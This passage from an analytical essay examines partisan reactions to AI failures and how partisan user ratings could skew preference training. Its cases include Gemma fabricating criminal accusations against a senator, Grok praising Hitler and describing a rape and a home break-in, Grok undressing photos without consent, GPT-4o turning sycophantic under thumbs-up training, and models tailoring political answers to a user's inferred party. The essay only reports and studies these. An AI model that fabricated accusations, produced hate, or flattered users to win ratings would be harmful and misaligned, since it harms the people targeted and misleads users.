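Critics who didn't share the right's politics also thought Google had failed. The technology newsletter Platformer mocked "right-leaning culture warriors" but called the diversity effort disastrous in the same article. It described a set of 1930s German soldiers with no white men as an obvious factual error. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, said Google's method "wasn't exactly elegant".

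These critics disagreed with the right mainly about the cause. Platformer thought the refusals were a bug, not a policy. It also defended Google's reason for adding diversity to users' requests, which was that image generators otherwise reproduce the stereotypes in their training data. Google had earlier failures of the opposite kind to worry about, such as when its photo-sorting software classified Black people as gorillas.

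This fits the view that people share standards but disagree about intent. The evidence is weak, though, because a newsletter and a former OpenAI employee don't represent the Democratic Party. Neither Axios nor Platformer quotes a Democratic official, so their accounts don't show whether Democrats in office condemned, excused or ignored the images.

### Gemma's accusation against Senator Blackburn

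Senator Marsha Blackburn's dispute with Google began at a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025. She told Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, that the company's Gemma model had falsely linked the activist Robby Starbuck to child rape and had claimed that she defended him. Erickson answered that such fabrications were a known issue and Google was working hard to reduce them. According to the exchange that Blackburn's office published, she replied, "Shut it down." She sent her letter about Gemma's invented story of a state trooper the next day.

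About a day after the letter, on the evening of October 31, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, because people were using the model to ask factual questions. "We never intended this to be a consumer tool," the company wrote, in a statement reproduced in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), a release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Developers could still use Gemma in their own software.

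Google made a similar argument in its written reply a week later. The company said Gemma was a small model for developers to adapt and was not meant as a factual assistant, and it also pointed to users who enter a misleading premise (Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025)). This moved part of the blame to whoever had asked the question.

Blackburn rejected the reply on November 21. Her best argument, set out in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), was nonpartisan. When someone asked Gemini, Google's main chatbot, the same question, it made up no accusation. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent such answers and had released Gemma without the safeguards. She also pointed out that developers had already copied the model into hundreds of other products, and that removing it from one website would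 not affect them.

Her charge of political bias is weaker. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (2025), the same small model gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question about several Democratic senators. The think tank argued that the model gave formulaic answers because it lacked reliable facts. It also disputed her statement that people had downloaded the model more than 200 million times, a figure that covers every version and size of Gemma.

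The Center for Data Innovation was arguing against Blackburn, so other people should repeat its check, which is fairly easy because Google has made the model available to download. If the result holds up, this incident comes closer than any of the others to the two-by-two design, because one model produced almost the same false charge against members of both parties and only the charge against a Republican became a national story.

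Partisan selectivity is one possible reason. Blackburn's letters describe the victims as conservatives and mention no Democrat, although a Democratic senator could have made the same complaint about a similar answer. But senators in both parties may not have known about such answers. Nobody sees a chatbot's false answer until someone asks the question, and Blackburn had just spent a hearing on the subject. Suppose Gemma would have answered the same way about all 100 senators. Then 99 of them, including 52 Republicans, made no such complaint, and their silence can't mean that they approved of false rape accusations against themselves.

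Her demand that Google shut its models down until it could control them would at least have protected Democratic senators too. Optimists expect this kind of benefit from partisan complaints, although in this case the fix covered only one of the places where people could use the model.

### Grok's praise of Hitler

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly to users on Elon Musk's social network X. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved it significantly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok that weekend to assume media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

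On July 8 an account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in far-left activism. Asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler and described camps as an effective method. It also called itself "MechaHitler". In other posts it described the rape of an X user, a scholar of racial segregation, and explained how to break into his home.

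The targets were therefore Jews in general, left-wing Jews in particular, and at least one man whose work was likely to draw attacks from the far right. Most American Jews vote for Democrats, but antisemitism does not harm one party the way a false charge against a Democratic senator would, and politicians in both parties publicly oppose it.

xAI took Grok offline shortly after 5 p.m. Central Time, about 16 hours after the code change that it later blamed (*Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* (Wendling, 2025)). Its explanations varied. On July 9 Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which, like Google's reply to Blackburn, put part of the blame on users. On July 12 he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In August xAI's head of legal affairs told lawmakers the reverse, that the underlying model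 was unaffected. An update had accidentally switched old instructions back on, she wrote, and the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", as Jewish Insider reported.

About a week after the posts, The Forward's *How Grok's Nazi escapade perfectly captured our antisemitic moment* stated that politicians had been "largely silent". That claim can be checked against four letters from members of Congress. The first, in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025) from Representative Josh Gottheimer's office, called the posts "utterly depraved". The second, from a task force on antisemitism and posted by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), called xAI's failure to prevent hate speech "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic". The other two went to the Pentagon, which had given xAI a contract worth up to $200 million days after the posts. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon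 about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) covers the earlier of these.

| Letter | Sent to | Democrats who signed | Republicans who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House members, July 10, 2025 | Musk | 19 | 1 |
| Antisemitism task force, July 21, 2025 | Musk | 14 | 2 |
| Jewish House Democrats, July 2025 | Pentagon | 10 | 0 |
| Senate Democrats, 2026 | Pentagon | 6 | 0 |

Thirty-two Democrats and three Republicans in Congress signed at least one of the two letters to Musk, counting once the Democrat who signed both. That was 12% of the roughly 260 Democrats and 1% of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress at the time.

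The Forward was partly right, since more than nine in ten members of Congress signed neither letter. But its claim fits Republicans much better than Democrats, and it overlooks the House letter, which was already public. Congress was also fairly vocal compared with its response to other AI failures. Blackburn, for example, was the only signer of her letter to Google. The Forward also complained that no government agency had announced an investigation. The letters don't resolve that separate complaint, since Musk was free to ignore them.

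The three Republicans signed the same harshly worded letter as the Democrats. One of them, Don Bacon of Nebraska, also wrote in a public post that "we cannot be bystanders when it comes to antisemitism". He told the Nebraska Examiner that the First Amendment may protect hate speech but that private companies can and should restrict it, a position consistent with his party's usual objection to government limits on speech. Bacon co-chaired a House task force on antisemitism, and the other two Republicans, Senator James Lankford and Representative Chris Smith, signed the task force's letter. People whose job is to oppose a particular harm may find it easier to criticize a company their own side likes.

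No Republican signed either letter to the Pentagon. Criticizing the Pentagon in 2025 meant criticizing a Republican administration, whereas criticizing Musk did not, particularly after he and President Trump publicly attacked each other that June. But Democrats organized both letters, and it is unclear from the accounts whether they asked any Republicans to sign.

The Forward suggested fear as another explanation for the quiet response. Jewish organizations that wanted to work with the White House could not easily attack a company close to it. Calling for advertisers to boycott X, as the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) had done in 2022, risked trouble with a Federal Trade Commission that was trying to ban such boycotts. Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) reports that the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, did condemn the posts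 and thanked the lawmakers who wrote the House letter for leading a bipartisan response. People who keep quiet out of fear may judge an AI failure just as harshly as people who speak up, so counting public statements could make them look more selective than they are.

The injured side did not always stay angry, either. Tom Suozzi, a Democrat who had led the House letter, said he was encouraged by xAI's "thorough response" in August, though he warned companies to guard against bigoted outputs. Blackburn had called Google's reply a desperate attempt to dodge accountability. Party alone does not explain why Suozzi was easier on Musk than Blackburn was on Google. One difference is that xAI listed specific changes, including deleted instructions and new tests before each release, while Blackburn complained that Google had not explained how it would prevent another fabrication.

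### Missouri's complaint about rankings of presidents

The day after Grok's posts, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, took up a different complaint about chatbots and antisemitism. It started with MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group that had asked six chatbots on June 23 to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last. Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer.

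Bailey wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to demand internal records on how their chatbots had come to rank Trump unfavorably. He warned that the companies might have broken Missouri's consumer protection law by presenting biased answers as neutral. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) said that Copilot had ranked Trump last, although according to the test he cited, it had refused to rank anyone. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's own press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, attributed the last-place rankings only to the other three companies' chatbots.

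The rankings were probably not an AI failure. Bailey pointed to Trump's move of the American embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and his Jewish relatives. When the Jewish Telegraphic Agency asked ChatGPT the question, the chatbot cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal (The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*). People can accept all of these facts and still disagree about the ranking, so putting Trump last doesn't break a shared standard the way getting one of the facts wrong would.

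Some of the sharpest criticism of Bailey came from outside the left. *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* (Brown, 2025) appeared in Reason, a libertarian magazine that also defends conservatives' right to boycott technology companies. Brown argued that no honest judge would find an objective answer to a question about the best president. She also noted that Bailey had objected when the Biden administration put similar pressure on social networks. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek called the theory that such a ranking of presidents could be fraud "performatively ridiculous."

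OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked. Platformer also saw no leader of an AI company publicly defend the right to produce such answers.

Platformer also noticed that Bailey had sent no letter to xAI, whose chatbot had just praised Hitler. This looks like a clear case of selectivity, since in the same week he objected to chatbots that criticized Trump over antisemitism but not to one that was itself antisemitic. A milder explanation is that his office had probably drafted the letters before July 8. Another is that Grok had given the answer he wanted in the test the letters relied on, but this is a weak defense, because his legal argument was that companies falsely advertise their chatbots as factual, and xAI was marketing Grok as "truth-seeking". If he had wanted to protect Missourians from misleading claims about antisemitism, he could have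 written to xAI a week later.

Even so, the omission doesn't show why Bailey was selective. He might have cared more about harm to Trump than harm to Jews, or he might have wanted to spare Musk. MRC Free Speech America provides a small clue about which motive matters more, at least among activists. In June one of its vice presidents praised Musk for having "greater clarity than his competitors". In October, after Trump had helped arrange a deal between Israel and Hamas, MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked five chatbots whether critics should stop calling Trump an antisemite or a fascist, then accused Grok, Gemini and Copilot of taking part in "smears". Its opinion of Grok seems to have depended on Grok's answers about Trump, and Musk's ownership did not protect Grok from criticism.

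Democrats accused Republicans of selectivity at the time. On July 23, the day Trump signed his order against "woke" AI in federal agencies, Senator Markey's office (2025) published letters in which he wrote of "selective outrage". His example was a post from May in which Grok said that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, rather than Grok's praise of Hitler. He argued that Republicans in Congress would have opened an investigation if ChatGPT had claimed that its makers trained it to appeal to the left. That is plausible, but it compares a real event with a hypothetical one. A chatbot's statement about its own training is also poor evidence of what its maker did.

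### Audits by advocacy groups

Groups on both sides publish tests of chatbots to support their complaints, and the results depend heavily on what each group chooses to ask. In MRC Free Speech America's June test, Grok was one of two chatbots that gave the answer the group thought correct. Between August and October 2025, the ADL tested how well six models detected antisemitism, anti-Zionism and extremism. It ranked Grok last with 21 points, against 80 for Anthropic's Claude (The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*).

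Both results could be accurate, since a model can rate Trump favorably and still be bad at recognizing antisemitism. But each group had a stake in the outcome. MRC Free Speech America campaigns against what it sees as censorship of conservatives, and some of Grok's posts in July had attacked the ADL. MRC also described only one question and mentioned no repeat runs, although a chatbot may rank the presidents differently if asked again. Four of its six chatbots used web search and DeepSeek did not, so their answers drew on different kinds of information.

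A complaint from March 2026 has similar problems. Wynton Hall, who wrote a book on political bias in AI, asked Gemini which senators had made statements that broke Google's hate speech policy. Murray (2026) reports in *Google Gemini declares only GOP senators violate hate speech policy* that Gemini named several Republicans, including Blackburn, and no Democrats, and contrasts this with inflammatory remarks by two Democrats. Neither was a senator, so a correct answer to Hall's question could not have included them. A fair test would have outside judges rate statements by senators of both parties, then check whether Gemini flagged equally hateful ones equally often.

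Numbers from advocacy groups need the same care. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *When AI Echoes Hate* reports that X users reacted to Grok's praise of Hitler first with disgust and then, by July 10, mostly with fear. It did not separate Democrats from Republicans, so it cannot show whether their reactions differed. The group also reported that 44 million posts tagging Grok received 45 trillion views, which seems implausibly high because it works out to about a million views per post, or more than 5,000 for every person on Earth.

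Like Blackburn's letter, these audits can still alert a company or a researcher to something worth checking. The Center for Data Innovation's test of Gemma shows how a check can change the meaning of a complaint.

### Grok's sexualized images

Grok caused another controversy in January 2026, when X users prompted its image-editing tool to "undress" photographs of women and, in some reported cases, apparent children. According to YouGov's report on a British survey, the tool blocked fully nude pictures but would put people in bikinis or lingerie without their consent.

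The company warned users not to make illegal content, and Musk said that anyone who did would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also said that he was unaware of any images of nude minors and that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal" (Reader Supported News' *House Democrats Probe Musk and Grok Over Nonconsensual Undressing on X*). As with the Hitler posts, part of the blame went to users. That was more plausible this time because users had asked for the pictures, but xAI had built a tool that complied.

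eWeek's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk Over Grok's Sexualized AI Deepfakes* reports that three senior Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Musk that they were deeply concerned about xAI's "refusal to put a stop" to Grok's sexualized deepfakes, and gave him until March 5 to answer detailed questions. Democrats were in the minority and could not call hearings, so letters were one of the few ways they could press a company. Their letter therefore doesn't show that Republicans excused the deepfakes.

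This failure had no partisan target, since the tool's victims could be women and children regardless of politics. Loyalty to the victim's party therefore can't explain any difference between Democrats and Republicans, but opinions of Musk could. Pollsters could have helped test how much the maker matters by asking members of both parties how harshly they judged xAI. YouGov instead asked Americans that month what AI tools in general should be allowed to do, and Democrats and Republicans largely agreed.

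In Britain, YouGov found that opinions of Musk had not changed noticeably since September. In the new survey, 13% had a favorable view of him and 73% an unfavorable one. X was almost as unpopular, at 12% and 65%. With so many people already hostile, the figures had little room to fall, the same problem that Jungherr and colleagues had when they asked Democrats about the Republican Party. The lack of change is therefore only weak evidence that even a serious failure with child victims doesn't damage a maker's reputation.

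The images soon entered party politics. In 2026, Senate Democrats cited the sexualized pictures alongside the Hitler posts when they wrote to the Pentagon about its use of Grok. This turned a failure that could have hurt anyone into another argument against an administration decision, and a Republican could no longer condemn the pictures in those terms without also criticizing the Pentagon.

### Why the incidents can't settle the question

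| Incident | Who was hurt, or said to be | Maker | President at the time | Maker's first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images, February 2024 | White people | Google | Biden | Paused pictures of people a day after admitting the problem |
| Rankings of presidents, June 2025 | Trump | Google, Meta, OpenAI | Trump | OpenAI and Meta gave no comment |
| Praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Jews, left-wing activists | xAI | Trump | Took Grok offline the same day |
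| Accusation against Blackburn, October 2025 | A Republican senator | Google | Trump | Removed Gemma from AI Studio the next evening |
| Sexualized images, January 2026 | Women and children | xAI | Trump | Warned users |

In these cases, the company that built the model changes along with the group targeted. Google, Meta and OpenAI built the models behind the failures said to hurt conservatives or white people, and Musk's company built the one that attacked Jews and left-wing activists. A Republican who cares only about harm to Republicans would therefore have reacted to every case in the table in the same way as one who cares only about failures by those first three companies. MRC Free Speech America's October complaint about Grok is a useful exception, but it is only one complaint from one group.

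Severity varies even more. Few people would consider a low ranking for Trump as bad as a recommendation of death camps. The selectivity score could account for that difference, but it requires comparable ratings from both parties for both targets. The incidents provide at best three of those four ratings: Republicans' reactions to a failure that hurt a Republican, and both parties' reactions to one that hurt Jews and liberals. Democrats' reactions to the false accusation against Blackburn are missing, so the score can't be calculated. The letters are also an odd substitute for ratings, because whether a member of Congress signs depends on who is organizing the letter, which committees the member sits on and whether anyone asked.

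An opposition party also has reasons to draw attention to an AI failure that have nothing to do with the victim. Republicans could use Gemini's images against a Democratic president in an election year, and Democrats could use Grok's posts against a Pentagon under Republican control. Only one of the five incidents happened under a Democratic president, so there is no way to tell how the parties would have behaved with their positions reversed.

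The incidents also reached the public in different ways. Grok posted on a social network where millions of people could see its posts, and Gemini's pictures were easy to share and needed no explanation. Gemma's story about Blackburn appeared only when someone asked a particular question on a website for developers. Without her letter, few people would have had an opinion about it.

Famous cases can mislead us about how the public judges AI failures. A failure usually becomes famous because somebody complained, and the people most likely to complain are those whose side was hurt. Almost every well-known incident will therefore involve an angry injured side, even if the public as a whole judges fairly. Failures that drew no complaints, such as the answers Gemma apparently gave about Democratic senators, remain little known.

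Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by using Gemma, which is still available to download. They could ask it the same question about many senators from both parties and collect the false accusations it generates. The experiment with a fictional senator could then use these accusations, so that its wording came from a real failure.

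## What partisan ratings do to the training of AI models

Most AI failures never become news. If a chatbot invents a bribery charge in a private conversation, usually only one person sees it, and that person will probably do no more than click the thumbs-down button. Companies collect these clicks, and some use them to train later versions of their models. Partisan ratings could therefore change how a chatbot behaves even if nobody complains in public.

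### From a thumbs-down to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Its maker then trains it to give answers that people want, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known kind of preference training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) divides RLHF into three stages. First, the maker trains the model on good sample answers. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and the maker uses their choices to build a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the maker adjusts the language model to write more of the kind that scored well.

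The reward model usually learns its scores from a formula that links them to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers. Suppose A is an accurate answer about the Democratic senator, B contains the false bribery charge, and 70% of raters prefer A. Then A should score ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher than B. If Democrats and Republicans each make up half the raters, this gap is the same whether 70% of each party prefers A or every Democrat and only 40% of Republicans do. The standard method treats disagreement among raters as noise around one shared preference, so the scores don't reflect how the parties split.

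A user who clicks thumbs-down rates one answer without seeing an alternative. The maker can still train a model to predict which answers will get a thumbs-down and lower those answers' scores.

### How selectivity changes the penalty

Suppose a share *q* of the raters is on the left and the rest are on the right. Each rater gives a failure a thumbs-down with probability *a* if it hurts the rater's own side and *b* if it hurts the other side. The penalty for a failure is then the chance that a randomly chosen rater gives it a thumbs-down:

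- Failure that hurts the left: *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*
- Failure that hurts the right: (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

Subtracting the second from the first gives

penalty gap = (2*q* − 1)(*a* − *b*)

The first factor measures how one-sided the pool of raters is. The second is the selectivity score, calculated from thumbs-downs instead of ratings from 0 to 100. If either factor is zero, the gap disappears.

With *q* = 0.7, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, the penalty is 0.51 for a failure that hurts the left and 0.39 for one that hurts the right. Training would discourage the first kind more strongly, although nobody at the company chose to favor the left.

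Recruiting equal numbers of raters from both sides (*q* = 0.5) closes the gap between the two penalties, but both are then 0.45, whereas they would be 0.6 if everyone reacted as the injured side does. The two penalties always add up to *a* + *b*, so changing the mix of raters only moves the penalty from one kind of failure to the other.

With independents' ratings as the baseline, 0.45 is too lenient if they would give these failures a thumbs-down 60% of the time, and too harsh if they would do so only 30% of the time.

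A third possibility is that the model adapts to each user. The penalty is then 0.6 for failures that hurt the user's own political side and 0.3 for failures that hurt the other side.

These differences can grow during training. In a common idealization of the last stage, training multiplies the odds of a failure by e^(−*d*/β), where *d* is how far the failure scores below a harmless answer and β is how tightly the maker ties the new model to the old one. Suppose that before this stage a chatbot makes a false charge in 2,000 of every 100,000 answers about politicians. Suppose also that harmless answers get a thumbs-down 5% of the time, an answer's score is minus its chance of a thumbs-down, and β is 0.1. The table shows the penalties and how many false charges would remain per 100,000 answers.

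| Whose ratings train the model | Penalty, left hurt | Penalty, right hurt | False charges left, left hurt | False charges left, right hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% left, 30% right | 0.51 | 0.39 | 21 | 68 |
| Half left, half right | 0.45 | 0.45 | 37 | 37 |
| One left-leaning user | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | 167 |
| Everyone as harsh as the injured side | 0.60 | 0.60 | 8 | 8 |

A penalty gap of 12 points leaves more than three times as many false charges against the right as against the left. Balanced raters eliminate that difference but still leave over four times as many false charges as raters who are always as harsh as the injured side. These ratios depend heavily on β. With β = 1, the first row would be about 1,270 and 1,430, a much smaller difference, but the training would also have corrected very little.

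The example probably exaggerates selectivity too. If people's annoyance at a failure follows a bell curve, and about 45% overall are annoyed enough to give a thumbs-down, the average bias in Ditto and colleagues' review would make *a* − *b* about 20 points. The gap Jungherr and colleagues found for campaign deception would make it about 7. With 70% of raters on the left, the penalty gap would then be 8 points using the first estimate and just under 3 using the second, instead of 12.

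Partisan feeling may also matter less when people compare two answers. A Republican who isn't bothered by a false charge against a Democrat may still prefer the accurate answer when he sees both. His indifference does more damage if the false answer is more appealing in some other way, such as being more detailed or more fun to read.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI found that users' ratings could help push a model in a direction the company didn't want. On April 24 it began releasing an update of GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably sycophantic, flattering people, confirming their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company recognized a problem, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

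According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the clicks probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

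The effect of partisan ratings also depends on their weight in training. Suppose the main signal checks facts and gives false charges against either party a penalty of 0.9. If that signal has 80% of the weight and ratings from the 70% left-leaning pool of users have the rest, the combined penalties are 0.82 for one party and 0.80 for the other. With equal weights, they are about 0.71 and 0.65. Selective raters therefore have less effect when a company checks facts well and gives users' ratings little weight.

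OpenAI's tests before the release missed the model's flattery. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the positive user data. It has since said it will treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release.

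A partisan tilt could pass the same checks. If a new version were more careful about each user's own side and less careful about the other, users might click thumbs-up more often, which would count as an improvement in the trial.

OpenAI didn't report any partisan effect, though, and the update also changed other things, including how the model used memory and recent data. The episode shows that clicks can plausibly contribute to bad behavior in a product used by millions of people, but it doesn't show how much they contributed or how Democrats' clicks differed from Republicans'.

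### What is known about the raters

Outsiders can't calculate *q* or *a* − *b* in the penalty formula, because the available data sets typically record the prompt, the answers and which answer a rater preferred, but not the rater's politics. As of December 2026, no published study appears to show how Democrats and Republicans rated the same AI failures in data that a company used for training.

Other research suggests that the choice of raters can change ratings considerably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two data sets used to study this kind of training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

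These raters were inconsistent, which is different from being partisan. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express an opinion, because people will answer a question they have never thought about. Such ratings could reduce selectivity. If 40% of raters clicked at random, choosing thumbs-down half the time, *a* would fall from 0.6 to 0.56 and *b* would rise from 0.3 to 0.38, so the difference would shrink from 30 points to 18. But the inconsistency in the two data sets leaned in one direction, so a company can't assume that careless ratings cancel out.

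Whether a company should correct for partisan ratings depends on what it wants from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who supply evidence and raters who have a right to decide. For the false bribery charge, ratings are best understood as evidence, because court records can show whether prosecutors charged the senator. A company therefore has good reason to discount a rater who lets the error pass because of the senator's party.

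It is less clear how to handle disagreement about whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on abortion. There may be no correct answer, and a company might reasonably want the public to decide, in which case it makes little sense to drop raters because they disagree with each other. Insults fall somewhere between the two cases, since most people accept that a chatbot shouldn't insult politicians but may disagree about what counts as an insult.

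The closest evidence from a working rating system comes from Birdwatch, a program that Twitter started in January 2021. Volunteers wrote notes on tweets they thought were misleading and rated each other's notes. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied these ratings in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022) and found that the users' politics predicted their judgments far better than the content did. Users were more likely to write negative notes on tweets from the other side and to rate notes from the other side as unhelpful.

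This is how *a* > *b* would look outside a laboratory, but the comparison with AI is loose. The volunteers chose which tweets to judge, so the tweets from each side may have differed in accuracy. Also, the author varied, not the target. Still, people who choose to rate a chatbot's answers about politics are volunteers too, and they may care about politics as much as Birdwatch's users did.

### Answers that change with the user

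There is better evidence that chatbots adapt their political answers to the person asking. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely. Sometimes they added a line such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

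| What the model learned about the questioner | Share of answers closer to Democrats', across the six models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left, partly because the models had less room to move left. They may also have already assumed that the unnamed questioner was on the left. When they were asked which answer that person wanted to hear, 75% of the time they chose the one that Democrats favor. They usually described the questioner as a researcher or pollster.

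Törnberg and Schimmel think preference training plausibly reinforces models' habit of agreeing with users, since raters tend to reward agreement, but they didn't test that. Their questions were also about opinions, and a model that tells a Republican what he wants to hear about taxes won't necessarily make false criminal accusations against Democratic senators.

Real users rarely state their party, but ChatGPT can remember their earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton tested whether this memory changes ChatGPT's political answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) covers 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, a browser extension asked ChatGPT the same political questions through each user's own account. It asked each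 question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

Asking twice was necessary because ChatGPT's answers can vary even when the question is the same. Two AI models from different companies then scored each answer's slant on a seven-point scale from −3 (most pro-Democratic) to +3 (most pro-Republican). The models had no information about which answers had used memory. Participants had told the researchers their party, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT.

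With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own side. Two answers without memory also differed from each other in slant, and the difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The AI judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasized.

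Some individual changes were much larger. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on. But the researchers picked this case as an illustration, and the average is a better guide to what most users saw.

The average shift is far smaller than the swings Törnberg and Schimmel produced, probably because a remembered conversation is a weaker hint than a plain statement of party, and because survey questions force a model to choose an answer. The average might still understate personalization, since ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off.

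The Princeton results are preliminary and don't show that ratings caused the shift. A model might emphasize health care for a nurse because that makes the answer more useful, and nurses who lean left would then see more of the issues Democrats like to talk about. To test whether ratings matter, OpenAI would have to train two versions of a model, one with users' clicks and one without, and run both in the same accounts.

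If ratings teach a model to adapt to each user's politics, they could undermine the checking that optimists expect from partisans. A Republican activist who asks about Republican senators from his own account would get careful answers. The false charges against those senators would appear mostly in answers to Democrats, who are less likely to report them.

### Bridging

Twitter's answer to partisan rating was bridging, which gives weight to a rating or comment when people who usually disagree both support it. The company, now X, still uses it to decide which notes to show in the program, which it has renamed Community Notes. *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper by Stefan Wojcik and colleagues, sets out the method. An algorithm tries to predict how rater *u* will rate note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

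predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

In this formula, μ is a baseline for all ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is. *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and *f*ₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one end of the range of viewpoints. *i*ₙ is the support for the note that raters' viewpoints can't explain. X shows a note only if *i*ₙ reaches the published threshold of about 0.40.

The algorithm has no data on party affiliation, so it estimates each viewpoint from the ratings by finding the values that best fit all of them together. It also pulls every value toward zero, with a stronger pull on *i*ₙ than on the viewpoint terms, so it attributes a note's popularity to viewpoint where it can.

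A small example shows how this differs from counting votes. Suppose 90 raters on the left (*f*ᵤ = −1) and 10 on the right (*f*ᵤ = +1) judge two notes. All the raters are equally generous, μ is 0.3, and the example leaves out the pull toward zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 10% | 70% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 82% | 79% |
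| Appeal to one side (*f*ₙ) | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Support across viewpoints (*i*ₙ) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

Note B is shown even though Note A wins the vote. The 9-to-1 majority of left-leaning raters doesn't help Note A because *i*ₙ depends on the midpoint between the two sides, not on how many raters each has.

But Note A might be true. If it corrects a false claim that many people on the right believe, they may rate it unhelpful because they dislike it, and the algorithm can't distinguish their ratings from low ratings that a note deserves. Bridging may therefore leave out accurate corrections on subjects where the parties disagree about facts.

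It is hard to say how often this happens. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked at 29,294 posts on X from early 2026 that at least one user had asked Grok to verify. Volunteers had written a note on 15.6% of them, and X displayed a note on 3.3%, so about four in five posts with a note had none on display. But some of those notes may have been poor, and others may have had too few ratings. Most of the posts had no note to display because nobody had written one, and many didn't need a correction. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true.

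X also displays only notes that call a post misleading, so some accurate notes stay hidden whatever their ratings. The rule excludes 2,981 notes that contributors wrote confirming that one of the questioned posts was accurate. Wack and Warren point out that changing the bridging formula would not fix this, because the cause is a display rule.

### Training on bridged ratings

A company could also use bridging in preference training by rewarding a chatbot for answers that both sides support. The effect on the penalty for AI failures depends on how the company combines the two sides' ratings. If it uses the midpoint, as in the notes example, the penalty is (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45 for a failure that hurts either side, even when 70% of raters are on the left. Like a balanced pool, this removes the tilt but not the weakening.

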